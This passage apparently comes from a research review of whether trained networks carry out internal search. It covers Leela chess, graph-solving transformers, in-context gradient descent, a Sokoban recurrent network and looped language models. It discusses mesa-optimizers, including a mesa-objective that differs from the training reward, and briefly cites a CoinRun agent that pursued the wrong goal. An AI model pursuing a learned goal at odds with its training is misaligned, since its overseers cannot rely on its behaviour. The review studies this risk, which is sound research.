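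A newer Leela network seems to process candidate moves along separate paths. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's layers down into features, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". For each position, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on each of the two leading moves. The two lists shared only 7% of their features on average, and 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. Disabling a feature also affected later features on the same path much more than those on the rival path.

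Leela's network evaluates candidates in parallel and compares them most clearly in the last step, which turns scores into probabilities. Vendrov's definition of search, evaluating candidates and returning the best, might cover this. It might also cover an image classifier that scores a thousand labels and picks one, so the definition doesn't do much to settle whether the network searches. Unlike the classifier's scores, some of Leela's depend on the consequences of later moves.

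### When heuristics override look-ahead

A network may contain a look-ahead mechanism that doesn't decide its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) re-examined the network from the 2024 study and worked out which move it would choose if it stopped after each layer. In one puzzle, the preferred move changed from a queen move to a greedy capture, then to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and finally to the correct knight sacrifice. This resembles the stack of heuristics that Hobbhahn and Peigné described, in which different layers apply different heuristics.

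In 8,648 difficult puzzles, some intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output didn't. Look-ahead still worked in these positions. A probe identified the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved, and cutting the connection in layer 12 still lowered the probability of the correct move. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers shifted the activations in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved.

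When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the failed puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training objective doesn't explain the errors. They suggest the network learned a preference for safety that works in ordinary games but fails in rare positions. Lin and colleagues found a similar case in the newer network, which gave only a 28.8% probability to a queen move that delivered immediate checkmate. Disabling a feature that detected one of the player's own pawns raised the probability to 90.6%.

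These results support the heuristics view more strongly than the discovery of look-ahead alone would suggest. Leela has a mechanism that resembles part of a search, but other learned preferences sometimes override its result. A researcher who assumed that this mechanism controlled the network's behaviour would predict the wrong move in thousands of puzzles.

### AlphaGo Zero without its tree search

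*Clarifying mesa-optimization* correctly gives AlphaGo Zero's rating without tree search as 3055, but its claim that this is above the best human players is almost certainly wrong. The rating comes from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, who rated earlier versions of AlphaGo on the same scale. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3144. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, was rated 3739.

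Under the Elo system, a player who faces an opponent rated d points higher has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

AlphaGo Lee's 80% score against Lee Sedol corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, which would put Sedol near 3500. AlphaGo Zero's network would then score about 7% against him. Five games give only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the network alone was well below the best humans. With tree search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5185, more than 2,000 points higher, so the network's heuristics were strong but far from a substitute for search.

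Similar claims about chess also need care. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) says the best chess networks that use almost no search play "at up to human master strength". It avoids the word "grandmaster" because the evidence consists of online blitz games, ratings against other programs and a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. One of these systems also relies on outside code to run a small search, in which the network evaluates the position after every legal move.

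Ratings for the same network can vary too. Jenner and colleagues reported a Lichess rating of over 2600 for the Leela network, while Sandmann and colleagues measured between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time limit. Sandmann's group added some randomness to the opening moves, which may explain part of the difference.

### Mazes, graphs and knapsacks

Leela learned from the results of a search on a complicated game, so smaller networks give a cleaner test of the prediction that networks won't solve problems by repeating the same procedure. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on trees, which are sets of points connected by branches without loops. Each tree had 16 points, and the transformer had to write out the path from the root to a chosen endpoint. It was right on 99.7% of 15,000 trees that were not in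 its training data.

The first layer gathers information about which points are connected. Each later layer can move one step back from the goal towards the root, so a single forward pass can cover five steps. To check this explanation, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same point at the relevant step. The swap preserved almost all of the transformer's performance on paths of up to five steps. For longer paths, the transformer traces pieces of the route from several points at once and joins them. If that isn't enough, it falls back on a heuristic that checks whether the next points are dead ends.

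This result goes against the 2023 prediction, because successive layers repeat the same simple step. It also weakens the argument about copying, since gradient descent built that step several times. However, the main procedure is hardly a search, because it doesn't compare any options. Every point in a tree has only one point above it, so a path traced back from the goal never branches.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) tested small transformers on harder problems, in which routes can split and rejoin. The transformers had to name the next point on a route to a goal. For each point, the trained networks stored a set of points reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets to extend their range. This is essentially the method of the maze solver that doubles its distance with every layer. It explores the whole graph at once, so it is closer to a real search than tracing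 a path up a tree.

Whether a network learned this method depended on the training data. In randomly generated graphs, most problems needed only one or two steps of look-ahead, and networks trained on them did badly on longer routes. Networks trained on graphs designed to prevent shortcuts were almost always right. One trained on problems with up to 12 steps of look-ahead could also handle 13 and 14, but no more. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and neither adding parameters nor letting the network write out intermediate steps solved this.

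These findings fit Hubinger and colleagues' argument that varied tasks favor search, and Vendrov's exception for settings where shortcuts don't work. They also suggest that ordinary data, which contains many shortcuts, may not produce such clean algorithms.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows that for depth-first search, which follows one route until it has to turn back, a one-layer transformer's size must grow with the square of the number of points N. A two-layer transformer needs only about N log N. For 1,000 points, that is roughly a million compared with 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Each further layer doubles how far the transformer can check before each move. The paper also proves that training can find the two-layer solution, but the proof assumes a fixed first layer and a specially arranged set of graphs. It notes that large trained models seem to search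 only approximately, using heuristics.

Studies of maze-solving transformers have mostly found internal representations of the maze. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) examined two six-layer transformers that solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. Attention heads in the first layer build a representation of the maze, and experiments that altered this representation showed that the models use it. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) had also examined how such networks represent mazes. A network could use such a representation to search for a route or could apply heuristics to it, so these studies don't settle how the networks choose a route.

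The knapsack prediction appears to be untested. *Provably Good Solutions to the Knapsack Problem via Neural Networks* (2020) describes a hand-built network that performs dynamic programming exactly. The network takes the current table of results and one item, and updates the table using three hidden layers. A feed-forward version for 20 items would need 60 hidden layers, with the same three-layer block repeated 20 times. Hobbhahn and Peigné expected that training would not produce this sort of duplication.

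*KNARsack* (2025) trained a network on knapsack problems by teaching it to build the dynamic programming table, so it doesn't show what a network would learn from the problems and their answers alone. A proper test would leave the table out of training, vary the number of layers and the knapsack's weight limit, and then examine the algorithm the network learned.

### Planning in language models

In language models, researchers look for internal representations of words that the model will write later. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku often picks a rhyme before it writes the line. After a line of verse ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break. The next line normally ended in "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The model therefore had more than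 one candidate, and its choice shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. The experiment doesn't show that it worked out a line for each candidate and compared them.

Later papers tried to define planning more strictly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a model as planning only if an internal representation causes both a future word and a context that fits it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" should write "an" before it, not "a". The paper argues that decoding a future word isn't enough, because a probe could predict several future terms from a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that task doesn't require a plan. According to the paper, such planning emerges as models get larger. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly suppresses a feature for a future word and checks whether the words before it change too.

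*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's computation carries about later outputs before the model produces the next token. The paper found information about positions beyond the next one and interpreted it as planning. By the stricter standard, this is evidence that the model represents later outputs, and further experiments would have to show that this representation affects the words in between to establish planning.

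The rhyme result doesn't seem to hold for every transformer. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used activation patching to look for a plan at the line break in several models. The information there affected what the model wrote only in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, the influence moved from the last word of the previous line to the line break around layer 30, about halfway through the network. The paper concludes that strong representations of a future word don't guarantee such a planning site. Whether a model has one seems to depend on its size and design.

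None of these studies shows that a language model compares complete continuations within a forward pass. The example of Claude's two rhymes comes closest, but choosing between two words is a much smaller task than choosing between two plans.

### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

A network could also optimize internally without looking ahead, by fitting a small model to the examples in its prompt. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks for the number that goes with 3. A simple model is y = wx, and with N examples its error is

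L(w) = (1/2N) × Σ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives w = (η/N) × Σxᵢyᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

(η/N) × Σyᵢ(xᵢx).

An attention layer can compute this sum. If the attention weight for each example is xᵢx and the information drawn from it is yᵢ, the layer's output is the prediction after one gradient step, apart from the constant factor. With η = 0.2, this step gives w = 1 and a prediction of 3.

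The layer can also subtract its current prediction for each example from the answer stored there. This leaves errors of 1 and 2, and the next layer can repeat the operation on them. The prediction then rises to 4.5 after the second layer, to 5.25 after the third, and closer to the correct answer of 6 with each further layer.

Von Oswald and colleagues gave this construction in 2022. It uses linear attention, which leaves out the function that normally makes attention weights positive and makes them add up to one. They also trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems and found that its predictions closely matched one step of gradient descent. Deeper networks did better than ordinary gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs between steps.

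*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to sequences in which each item is a linear function of the one before, plus some noise. In the trained transformers, early layers paired neighbouring items so that later layers could treat each pair as an example of an input and its answer. Probes showed that the prediction of the next item improved from layer to layer, as it would if the layers were performing repeated optimization steps.

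A reader of *Clarifying mesa-optimization* pointed to another probe that partly recovered the weights of a regression model from the residual stream, apparently with better results in later layers. The same reader cited 12-layer transformers that could learn from examples in a prompt about as well as a small neural network trained on the same examples with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Averaging the nearest examples couldn't explain this. But 12 layers can't perform 5,000 sequential steps at one step per layer, so the comparison shows that the transformers learned well without identifying their method.

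The case for internal optimization is strong in the simple regression networks. These networks reduce an identifiable error by repeating the same step, which clearly meets the 2023 definition. But they only fit the examples in a prompt, and don't choose actions or plan to change anything outside it.

#### When training finds gradient descent

Even a one-layer network doesn't always learn this method. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied one layer of linear attention trained on sequences like those above, without the noise. They proved that training leads to one step of gradient descent on the squared error if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general the trained layer does something else. Even when it takes a gradient step, it recovers the true rule only if the data meet a stronger condition.

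In the earlier example, a step size of 0.4 would give exactly w = 2 from the inputs 1 and 2. With the inputs 2 and 4 and the same rule, it would give w = 8 instead of 2. A single step of fixed size therefore works well only if the inputs have similar properties across prompts.

#### Whether language models do it

It is much less clear that ordinary language models learn from the examples in their prompts by gradient descent. Some researchers proposed in 2022 that GPT models do this implicitly. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi disputed the idea in *Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023). They objected that experiments supporting it used networks trained specifically to learn from examples in a prompt, and that the hand-built constructions used weights unlike those of real language models.

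They also put examples in a prompt for the language model LLaMA-7B, and compared this with training the model on the same examples by gradient descent. The two methods changed the model's outputs differently, and the order of the examples affected each method differently.

This is good evidence against the claim that a prompt has the same effect as training the whole model. It is weaker evidence against the claim that language models run gradient descent on a small model represented in their activations, since that process needn't resemble changes to LLaMA's own weights. Those who make the second claim still need to identify the small model, its error and the layers that reduce that error.

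### How the 2023 predictions fared

| Prediction or expectation | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Chess networks use heuristics with some aspects of search | Mostly held in Leela |
| Maze solvers don't repeat one clean procedure | Failed in small networks trained on graphs; unresolved for mazes |
| Knapsack networks don't learn an exact algorithm | Apparently untested |
| Networks don't carry out gradient descent in their weights | Failed in small regression networks; disputed for language models |
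| General-purpose models use different circuits for chess and Go | Apparently untested |

The predictions failed on small, artificial tasks where one procedure solves every case and shortcuts help little. They did better on chess, where heuristics alone solve many positions. Since all of these networks are feed-forward, this suggests that the task explains more of the difference than Hobbhahn and Peigné allowed.

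Their point about copying also looks weaker, because training built the same step into successive layers in several of these networks. Their point about the limited number of steps has held up better. The tree solver needs extra methods for paths longer than five steps, and Leela's look-ahead fades by the seventh move. A network that can repeat its layers might therefore gain more from the extra steps than from saving space.

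## Whether recurrence turns heuristics into search

Hobbhahn and Peigné said recurrence was the change that would make them rethink their arguments. The most detailed evidence about this comes from a small recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, because researchers have traced part of its planning to individual weights. The evidence on recurrent language models is much less detailed.

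### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used levels with four boxes and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 0.1 for every step and 1 for moving a box off a target.

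The network has 1.29 million parameters and uses the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC) design, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It runs its three recurrent layers three times before each move and keeps its hidden state from one move to the next. It has no built-in game simulator or search procedure, and it learned only by reinforcement learning.

The first signs of planning came from the network's behaviour. It solves more levels if researchers show it the opening position several times before letting it move. Six of these "thinking steps" raise its success rate by 4.7%, and they help most on levels with long solutions. Without this extra time, it failed some levels that it could otherwise solve, and in those levels it put the first box on a target about four steps too early, which can block the remaining boxes.

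The network also learned to delay by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, which incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step and leaves the board unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues examined 13,702 of these cycles and found that most began in the first five steps of a level. The network's plan improved about 60% faster during the cycles than at comparable moments outside them, and giving the network six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. Vendrov's argument against inner search weakens when a model can add rounds for hard inputs, and here training produced a network that gets more rounds even at a penalty.

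### A plan in the hidden state

Heuristics that improve with time could produce the same behaviour, so the 2024 study also examined the network's hidden state. The researchers trained a probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box would move from there. It predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they edited the hidden state to change the probe's prediction to a different direction, the network's next action changed to match in 49% of cases on average. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked without causing an obvious blunder.

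This shows that the network has a plan and uses it, but a plan is only a sequence of future actions. The study defined search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. It didn't find a value for each plan in the hidden state, and the thinking time a level needed didn't correlate with how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The network did replace one route with another, but the study found no sign that it held two routes at once and compared them.

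Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, took a different view of a very similar network. They read its plan after each round of computation and saw routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several pieces growing at once. In some levels, the network first formed the obvious route, then switched to a longer one after the first turned out to be blocked. They thought this suggested a search that evaluates its plans, although their evidence for the evaluation consists of individual examples.

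Their evidence that the plan controls behaviour is stronger. They made 200 levels in which the network could push the last box to its target by a short or a long route. Editing the plan in the third layer made the network take the long route in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random edits of similar size.

Both teams also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, a feed-forward network, trained on the same game. A network can therefore form a plan without recurrence, so the question here is whether recurrence changes how it forms one.

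### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in the 2024 network. Its hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. They identified 59 as path channels, which store the plan. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 path channels, to match that number, still lowered it by 41.3%.

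The network updates these channels with kernels, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the values around it. It applies the same kernels at every square and in every round.

Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 6. The box has to be pushed right from squares 1 to 5. In simplified form, the "box right" channel fills in like this:

```
square     1     2     3     4     5     6
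start      box   .     .     .     .     target
round 1    >     .     .     .     >     target
round 2    >     >     .     >     >     target
round 3    >     >     >     >     >     target
```

In the first round, kernels that detect boxes and targets activate the squares at either end of a route. In each later round, extension kernels copy the activation one square ahead from the box and one square back from the target. The two pieces meet after three rounds, whereas a route growing from one end would take five. Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn a corner. These kernels have smaller weights, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks the way.

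Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the route from growing into them. The extension kernels copy negative values as well as positive ones, so a route that hits a wall weakens backwards from the dead end. In one level, a route growing back from the target continued straight at a junction, turned and ran into a wall. The negative values spread back along that branch until the other branch, which led to the box, could take over. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

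If two workable routes leave the same square, the channels for the two directions suppress each other, and the slightly stronger one quickly switches the other off. When the researchers removed the connections between those channels, both routes stayed active. In the intact network, other channels then turn the remaining box route into a path for the player and extract the next move. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks they had trained independently.

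### Whether the Sokoban network searches

This mechanism keeps several partial routes at once, predicts which square each push leads to and abandons routes that fail. Taufeeque and colleagues compare it with four usual components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of what actions do, a rule for what to explore next and a value function for choosing among the results. The value function is the weakest match.

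In one test, the network started with two half-finished routes in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route needed two more squares, the network completed both and chose the longer one, because that route's activation was stronger when it reached the target. The six extra squares would reduce the reward by about 0.6 points, at 0.1 per step. When the long route needed three more squares and the short one needed two, the network chose the short one.

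The network normally takes short routes because they finish first, not because it scores them higher. This may be why the 2024 study couldn't find a value for each plan. A route's strength is related to whether the network takes it, but doesn't measure how much reward the route will bring.

By the 2024 definition, the network generates alternatives and selects one, but its evaluation is rudimentary. Under the 2019 definition, a test for the exit was enough to count as the maze solver's mesa-objective, and the Sokoban network has a comparable test in the kernels that detect targets. It seems reasonable to call the network a mesa-optimizer whose mesa-objective is to connect boxes to targets. The 2025 study also makes this claim, and presents the network as proof that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. It notes that this objective differs from the training reward because it leaves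 out the penalty for each step, though the difference is harmless in this case.

Hobbhahn and Peigné expected researchers not to find an optimizer module, but researchers could have found one in this network, although it takes up more than half of the channels. The repeated step is also clean in Hobbhahn and Peigné's sense, but it has heuristics around it. The network breaks some ties in favour of moving down over moving right. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. The researchers also can't yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another.

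The design may also have helped, because a kernel connects neighbouring squares, as a push does in Sokoban. The researchers warn that a transformer or another kind of recurrent network might learn a different algorithm.

### Running a network for longer on larger puzzles

If a network has learned a general step, it should solve larger problems by repeating that step more often. Researchers have tested this by training recurrent networks on small mazes and running them for more rounds on larger ones. Longer runs let these networks solve larger mazes, but Knutson and colleagues (2024), cited by Taufeeque and colleagues, argue that the networks generalize poorly and don't implement correct algorithms.

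The Sokoban network does no better than this critique would suggest. It trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, and can solve simple zigzag levels of up to 15 by 15. From 16 by 16 onwards it fails, however much thinking time it gets. The 2025 study traced this to activation fading as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. A hand-written spreading program would work at any size without adjustment, whereas training produced a version strong enough for the distances in the training levels.

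Newer puzzle solvers organize their repetition more explicitly. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which combines two recurrent modules that run at different rates, and the Tiny Reasoning Model, which replaces them with one small network. This network repeatedly refines a hidden state and its current answer. The design doesn't require the network to hold competing answers, though its hidden state might contain some, and a high score on puzzles wouldn't show whether it does. Related designs stop once another round no longer changes the state, or are meant to settle into states that correspond to solutions.

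### What looped language models compute

A language model has no board from which researchers could read a plan, so they have mostly measured how its hidden state changes from one loop to the next. One of the most studied looped models is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues released in 2025. *LoopCD* (2026) describes Huginn's usual arrangement as two ordinary layers, four looped layers that run 32 times, and two more ordinary layers. The eight stored layers therefore provide 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications.

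In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared Huginn with three other models: Ouro (1.4 billion parameters), Parcae (770 million), and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted to use loops. They ran the models on 256 school mathematics problems and measured how far the state after each loop was from the state after 128 loops. Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama soon settled at a fixed point, where another loop leaves the state almost unchanged, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

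A simplified version of the loop shows how this can happen. Let x be one number in the hidden state and b the contribution that the input makes in each loop, so that

next x = ρx + b.

With b = 1 and ρ = 0.25, x goes from 0 to 1, 1.25 and 1.31, and settles at about 1.33. With ρ = 1, it goes to 1, 2, 3 and so on without settling. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with different values of ρ and at most 16 loops. The version with ρ = 0.25 predicted text about equally well when it ran more loops than in training, but the version with ρ = 1 got worse. The full-size models differ in a similar way. Ouro's performance drops when it runs more loops than in training, while Huginn's stays the same or improves.

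They also examined what happens within a loop. In an ordinary feed-forward transformer, early layers tend to mix information between tokens, middle layers build representations useful for answering questions, and late layers refine the next-token prediction. In Ouro and Parcae, each loop went through a similar full sequence of stages. The converted Llama repeated mainly the middle stages, because it has separate layers before and after the loop. Huginn mixed information in a pattern unlike that of any feed-forward model they knew, but a probe that read answers to multiple-choice questions from its hidden state improved sharply over about ten loops before levelling off.

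These results look more like refinement than search. If one pass through an ordinary transformer is a stack of heuristics, these models seem to apply a similar stack several times, each time to the previous round's result. *Solve the Loop* (2026) interprets the loops in a related way, as an approximation to calculating the fixed point directly.

However, settling at a fixed point doesn't rule out search. The maze solver that spreads from cell to cell also settles. In the maze at the beginning, it reaches the exit in round nine, and a tenth round would mark nothing new. Search differs from a heuristic in what the state contains before it settles. Average attention patterns and probe accuracy wouldn't reveal whether a model considered three answers and rejected two.

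The timing of when hidden states settle is also ambiguous evidence for search. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found that Huginn's hidden states settle after different numbers of loops for different tokens, and that a later token can settle before an earlier one. A token's position in the text correlates only weakly with when it settles (0.14). Variable-length search would produce these differences, but so would refinement that takes longer on harder tokens.

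### Coconut and breadth-first search

Researchers have made more specific claims about search in latent chain of thought, where hidden states replace written steps. Hao and colleagues developed one such model, Coconut. In ProsQA, one of its test tasks, the model is given a list of statements of the form "every A is a B" and must determine which of two categories something belongs to. It has to follow a chain of statements to the answer, and some chains do not lead there.

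Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut does this by breadth-first search, which follows all branches at once. A hidden state can in principle represent several branches together. If the statements lead from the starting point to both A and B, the first latent thought could be the average of the vectors for A and B, and the second could be the average of the vectors for everything one step further on. As evidence, they showed that the model's early latent thoughts spread probability over several candidates and that later ones concentrated it on fewer.

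Later tests cast doubt on this. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) points out that the original demonstration didn't show that Coconut needs the apparent search to solve the problems, and reports that the first thought already tends to put most of its probability on one candidate. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) examined a pretrained language model given Coconut's training and found that the correct answer dominated from the start. The model seemed to compute the answer in a single forward pass and then copy it from thought to thought.

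Two other papers describe related problems. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) argues that a pattern resembling breadth-first search doesn't establish that a model is searching, because a real search would have to hold wrong candidates that compete with the right one. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) found that Coconut's reasoning pattern collapsed when the model ran, and had to modify the model before testing the claim.

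Whether recurrence leads to search seems to depend on whether training starts from scratch or from a pretrained model. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports that models that learn latent reasoning from scratch carry out a parallel breadth-first search on ProsQA, but fine-tuned ones don't. A plausible explanation is that a pretrained model can already solve many of these problems in one pass, so fine-tuning does little to make it use the extra steps.

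### The same task with and without recurrence

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of recurrence. It compares five versions of one four-layer transformer, each trained from scratch on 400,000 problems similar to those in ProsQA. The first version answered immediately, the second wrote out a proof, and the third received six blank tokens to compute over. The other two fed hidden states back in for six latent thoughts. One still had access to the problem while answering, but the other, the bottleneck version, had only its six latent thoughts.

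The training problems needed chains of three to six statements. On these, both latent versions were almost perfect, and the blank-token and proof-writing versions also did well. On chains of seven to twelve statements, the latent versions were the most accurate and the proof-writing version was the worst.

The non-latent versions had learned shortcuts. In the training data, fewer statements tended to lead into the correct candidate than into the wrong one. When Cheng and Zhang reversed this difference without changing the answer, accuracy fell sharply in the version that answered immediately and the one with blank tokens. The version that wrote proofs used a similar cue to choose its first step. Changing either cue had little effect on the latent versions.

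To find out what the bottleneck version did instead, the researchers made pairs of problems that differed at one point in the chain and so had opposite answers. They then moved a single latent thought from one problem to the other. Early thoughts carried the effect of a change near the start of the chain, but only later thoughts carried the effect of a change further along. A search spreading from the start would encounter the changes in the same order.

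Eight of the network's 20 recurrent components were enough to reproduce 90.9% of its choices on new problems. One attention head finds the statements that begin with the categories reached so far and retrieves the categories they lead to. The next component helps write these into the following thought. Other heads then check which candidate matches. In effect, the network applies the spreading rule from the maze.

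The rule is only approximate. One thought can cover more than one step, so six thoughts can handle a chain of up to twelve statements. Running the network with five or seven thoughts instead of six made little difference to its accuracy.

This result is stronger evidence that architecture matters than the earlier graph experiments were. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, feed-forward networks learned to spread through a graph reliably when the training data ruled out shortcuts. Cheng and Zhang's data contained shortcuts, but the latent versions learned to spread anyway. The blank tokens are also a useful control because they add computation without sequential depth, and models given them didn't learn the same algorithm.

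But recurrence may not fully explain the result. The latent version that could reread the problem showed the spreading pattern less clearly, so the bottleneck may have encouraged search by cutting the answer off from cues in the text. The networks were also tiny, and none of them was a looped transformer.

### Clean search, refined heuristics or something between

In small networks trained from scratch, recurrence can produce something close to clean search. The Sokoban network and the bottleneck version each repeat one learned step that extends what they can reach. Hobbhahn and Peigné were therefore right to make an exception for recurrence, at least for tasks solved by finding a path.

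These networks search for a route that works, not the best of several. The Sokoban network takes a route that connects, and the bottleneck version only has to decide which of two candidates it can reach. Hubinger and colleagues worried about systems that rank plans by an objective of their own, but neither network ranks complete plans by how good their results would be. A system could probably build such a ranking on top of a reachability search, but recurrence alone didn't produce one in these networks.

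For language models, the evidence so far favours repeated refinement. This could be due to the training rather than the architecture. Predicting ordinary text rewards shortcuts on most tokens, and a model that first learned to answer in a single pass may keep doing so after it gains a loop. If so, a looped model might behave differently after long reinforcement learning on problems that one pass can't solve.

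Cheng and Zhang's method suggests a way to test whether a looped language model searches. Researchers could give the model two problems that differ at one point in a chain of reasoning, transfer its hidden state from one to the other after each loop, and see when the answer changes. If the model searches outward, differences deeper in the chain should take effect in later loops. If it finds the answer in the first loop and then refines it, the depth of the difference should matter little.

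## Whether search at test time replaces search inside the network

Recurrence gives a network more steps before it answers. Developers can also add search at test time without changing the network. An outside program can run this search, or the model can write it out. The system then compares options even if no single forward pass does, so training may put less pressure on the network to learn its own search.

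Hubinger and colleagues expected in 2019 that search at test time could replace search inside the network. In the design they had in mind, the network supplies only the objective, which scores each option, and hand-written code does the searching. This could also make the system easier to control, because developers know which part ranks the options and can train it directly. If a network has learned its own search, they first have to find its objective among millions of weights.

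Built-in search could instead teach the network itself to search, because developers of game-playing systems often train the network on the results of the search around it. If a program found a move by looking six moves ahead, a network that has to name the same move in one pass needs either excellent pattern recognition or some look-ahead of its own.

These predictions are compatible. Built-in search reduces what the system needs from the network at test time, but it can also raise the standard the network has to meet in training. Which effect is stronger depends on how well shortcuts can imitate the results of a search.

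### Direct and amortized optimization

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (2022), Beren Millidge distinguishes direct from amortized optimization. Direct optimization computes an answer for the case at hand, as a chess program does when it builds a new tree of moves for each position. Amortized optimization learns a map from cases to good answers and applies it to new cases. Collecting the answers and learning the map takes a lot of work, but that work is spread over every later use.

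Let x be a case, a an answer, and U(a, x) a measure of how good the answer is. A direct optimizer computes

a* = the a that makes U(a, x) largest.

An amortized optimizer starts with N cases whose good answers a₁, …, a_N somebody has already found. Training looks for weights φ that minimize

Σ L(f_φ(xᵢ), aᵢ),

where f_φ is the network and L measures how far its answer is from the recorded one. For a new case the system outputs f_φ(x) and never calculates U.

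With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best possible answer, whereas an amortized one would only reproduce the pattern of answers in its data more exactly. Millidge concludes that extra computation can take a direct optimizer arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, while an amortized one should mostly stay close to what it learned and is probably safer. But an amortized system can still learn the wrong goal and pursue it competently, as the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin did without a built-in planner.

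The commentary *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* says that a direct optimizer sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. The difference is that a direct optimizer's search can be hand-written. In these terms, the heuristics view is that a forward pass is almost entirely amortized optimization.

Like Hobbhahn and Peigné, Millidge doubted that a single forward pass had room for a powerful direct optimizer, though he was fairly uncertain. He treated a mesa-optimizer that forms across several passes, with information carried in the tokens, as a separate possibility.

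### How AlphaZero's search and network improve each other

AlphaZero combines both kinds of optimization. For each position, its network outputs a probability p(a) for every legal move a and an estimate v of the game's result. The probabilities steer the tree search towards promising moves, and v scores the positions the search reaches. The share of search visits each move receives gives new probabilities π(a), which are usually better than the network's.

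The program plays against itself in this way until the game ends with a result z. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, training then reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a).

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search makes 20 of its 100 visits to A, 70 to B and 10 to C. The formula's term for moves starts at 1.18 and falls to its minimum of 0.80 if the network learns to output 20%, 70% and 10%. When a similar position comes up again, the search starts with B and can use more of its visits to look further ahead. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* describes this as bootstrapping in both directions, since the network guides the planner and the planner improves the network's training data.

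The network gradually takes over work that the search used to do, but the search moves on to lines that the network can't yet evaluate accurately. AlphaGo Zero trained in much the same way and still gained more than 2,000 rating points from search at the end of training, so its network was far from taking over all of the search's work. Leela's network also learned from search results, and it looks several moves ahead in a single pass. A comparison with the same network trained on games without search would be needed to tell whether the search data encouraged this look-ahead or reduced the need for it.

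### Where the objective sits

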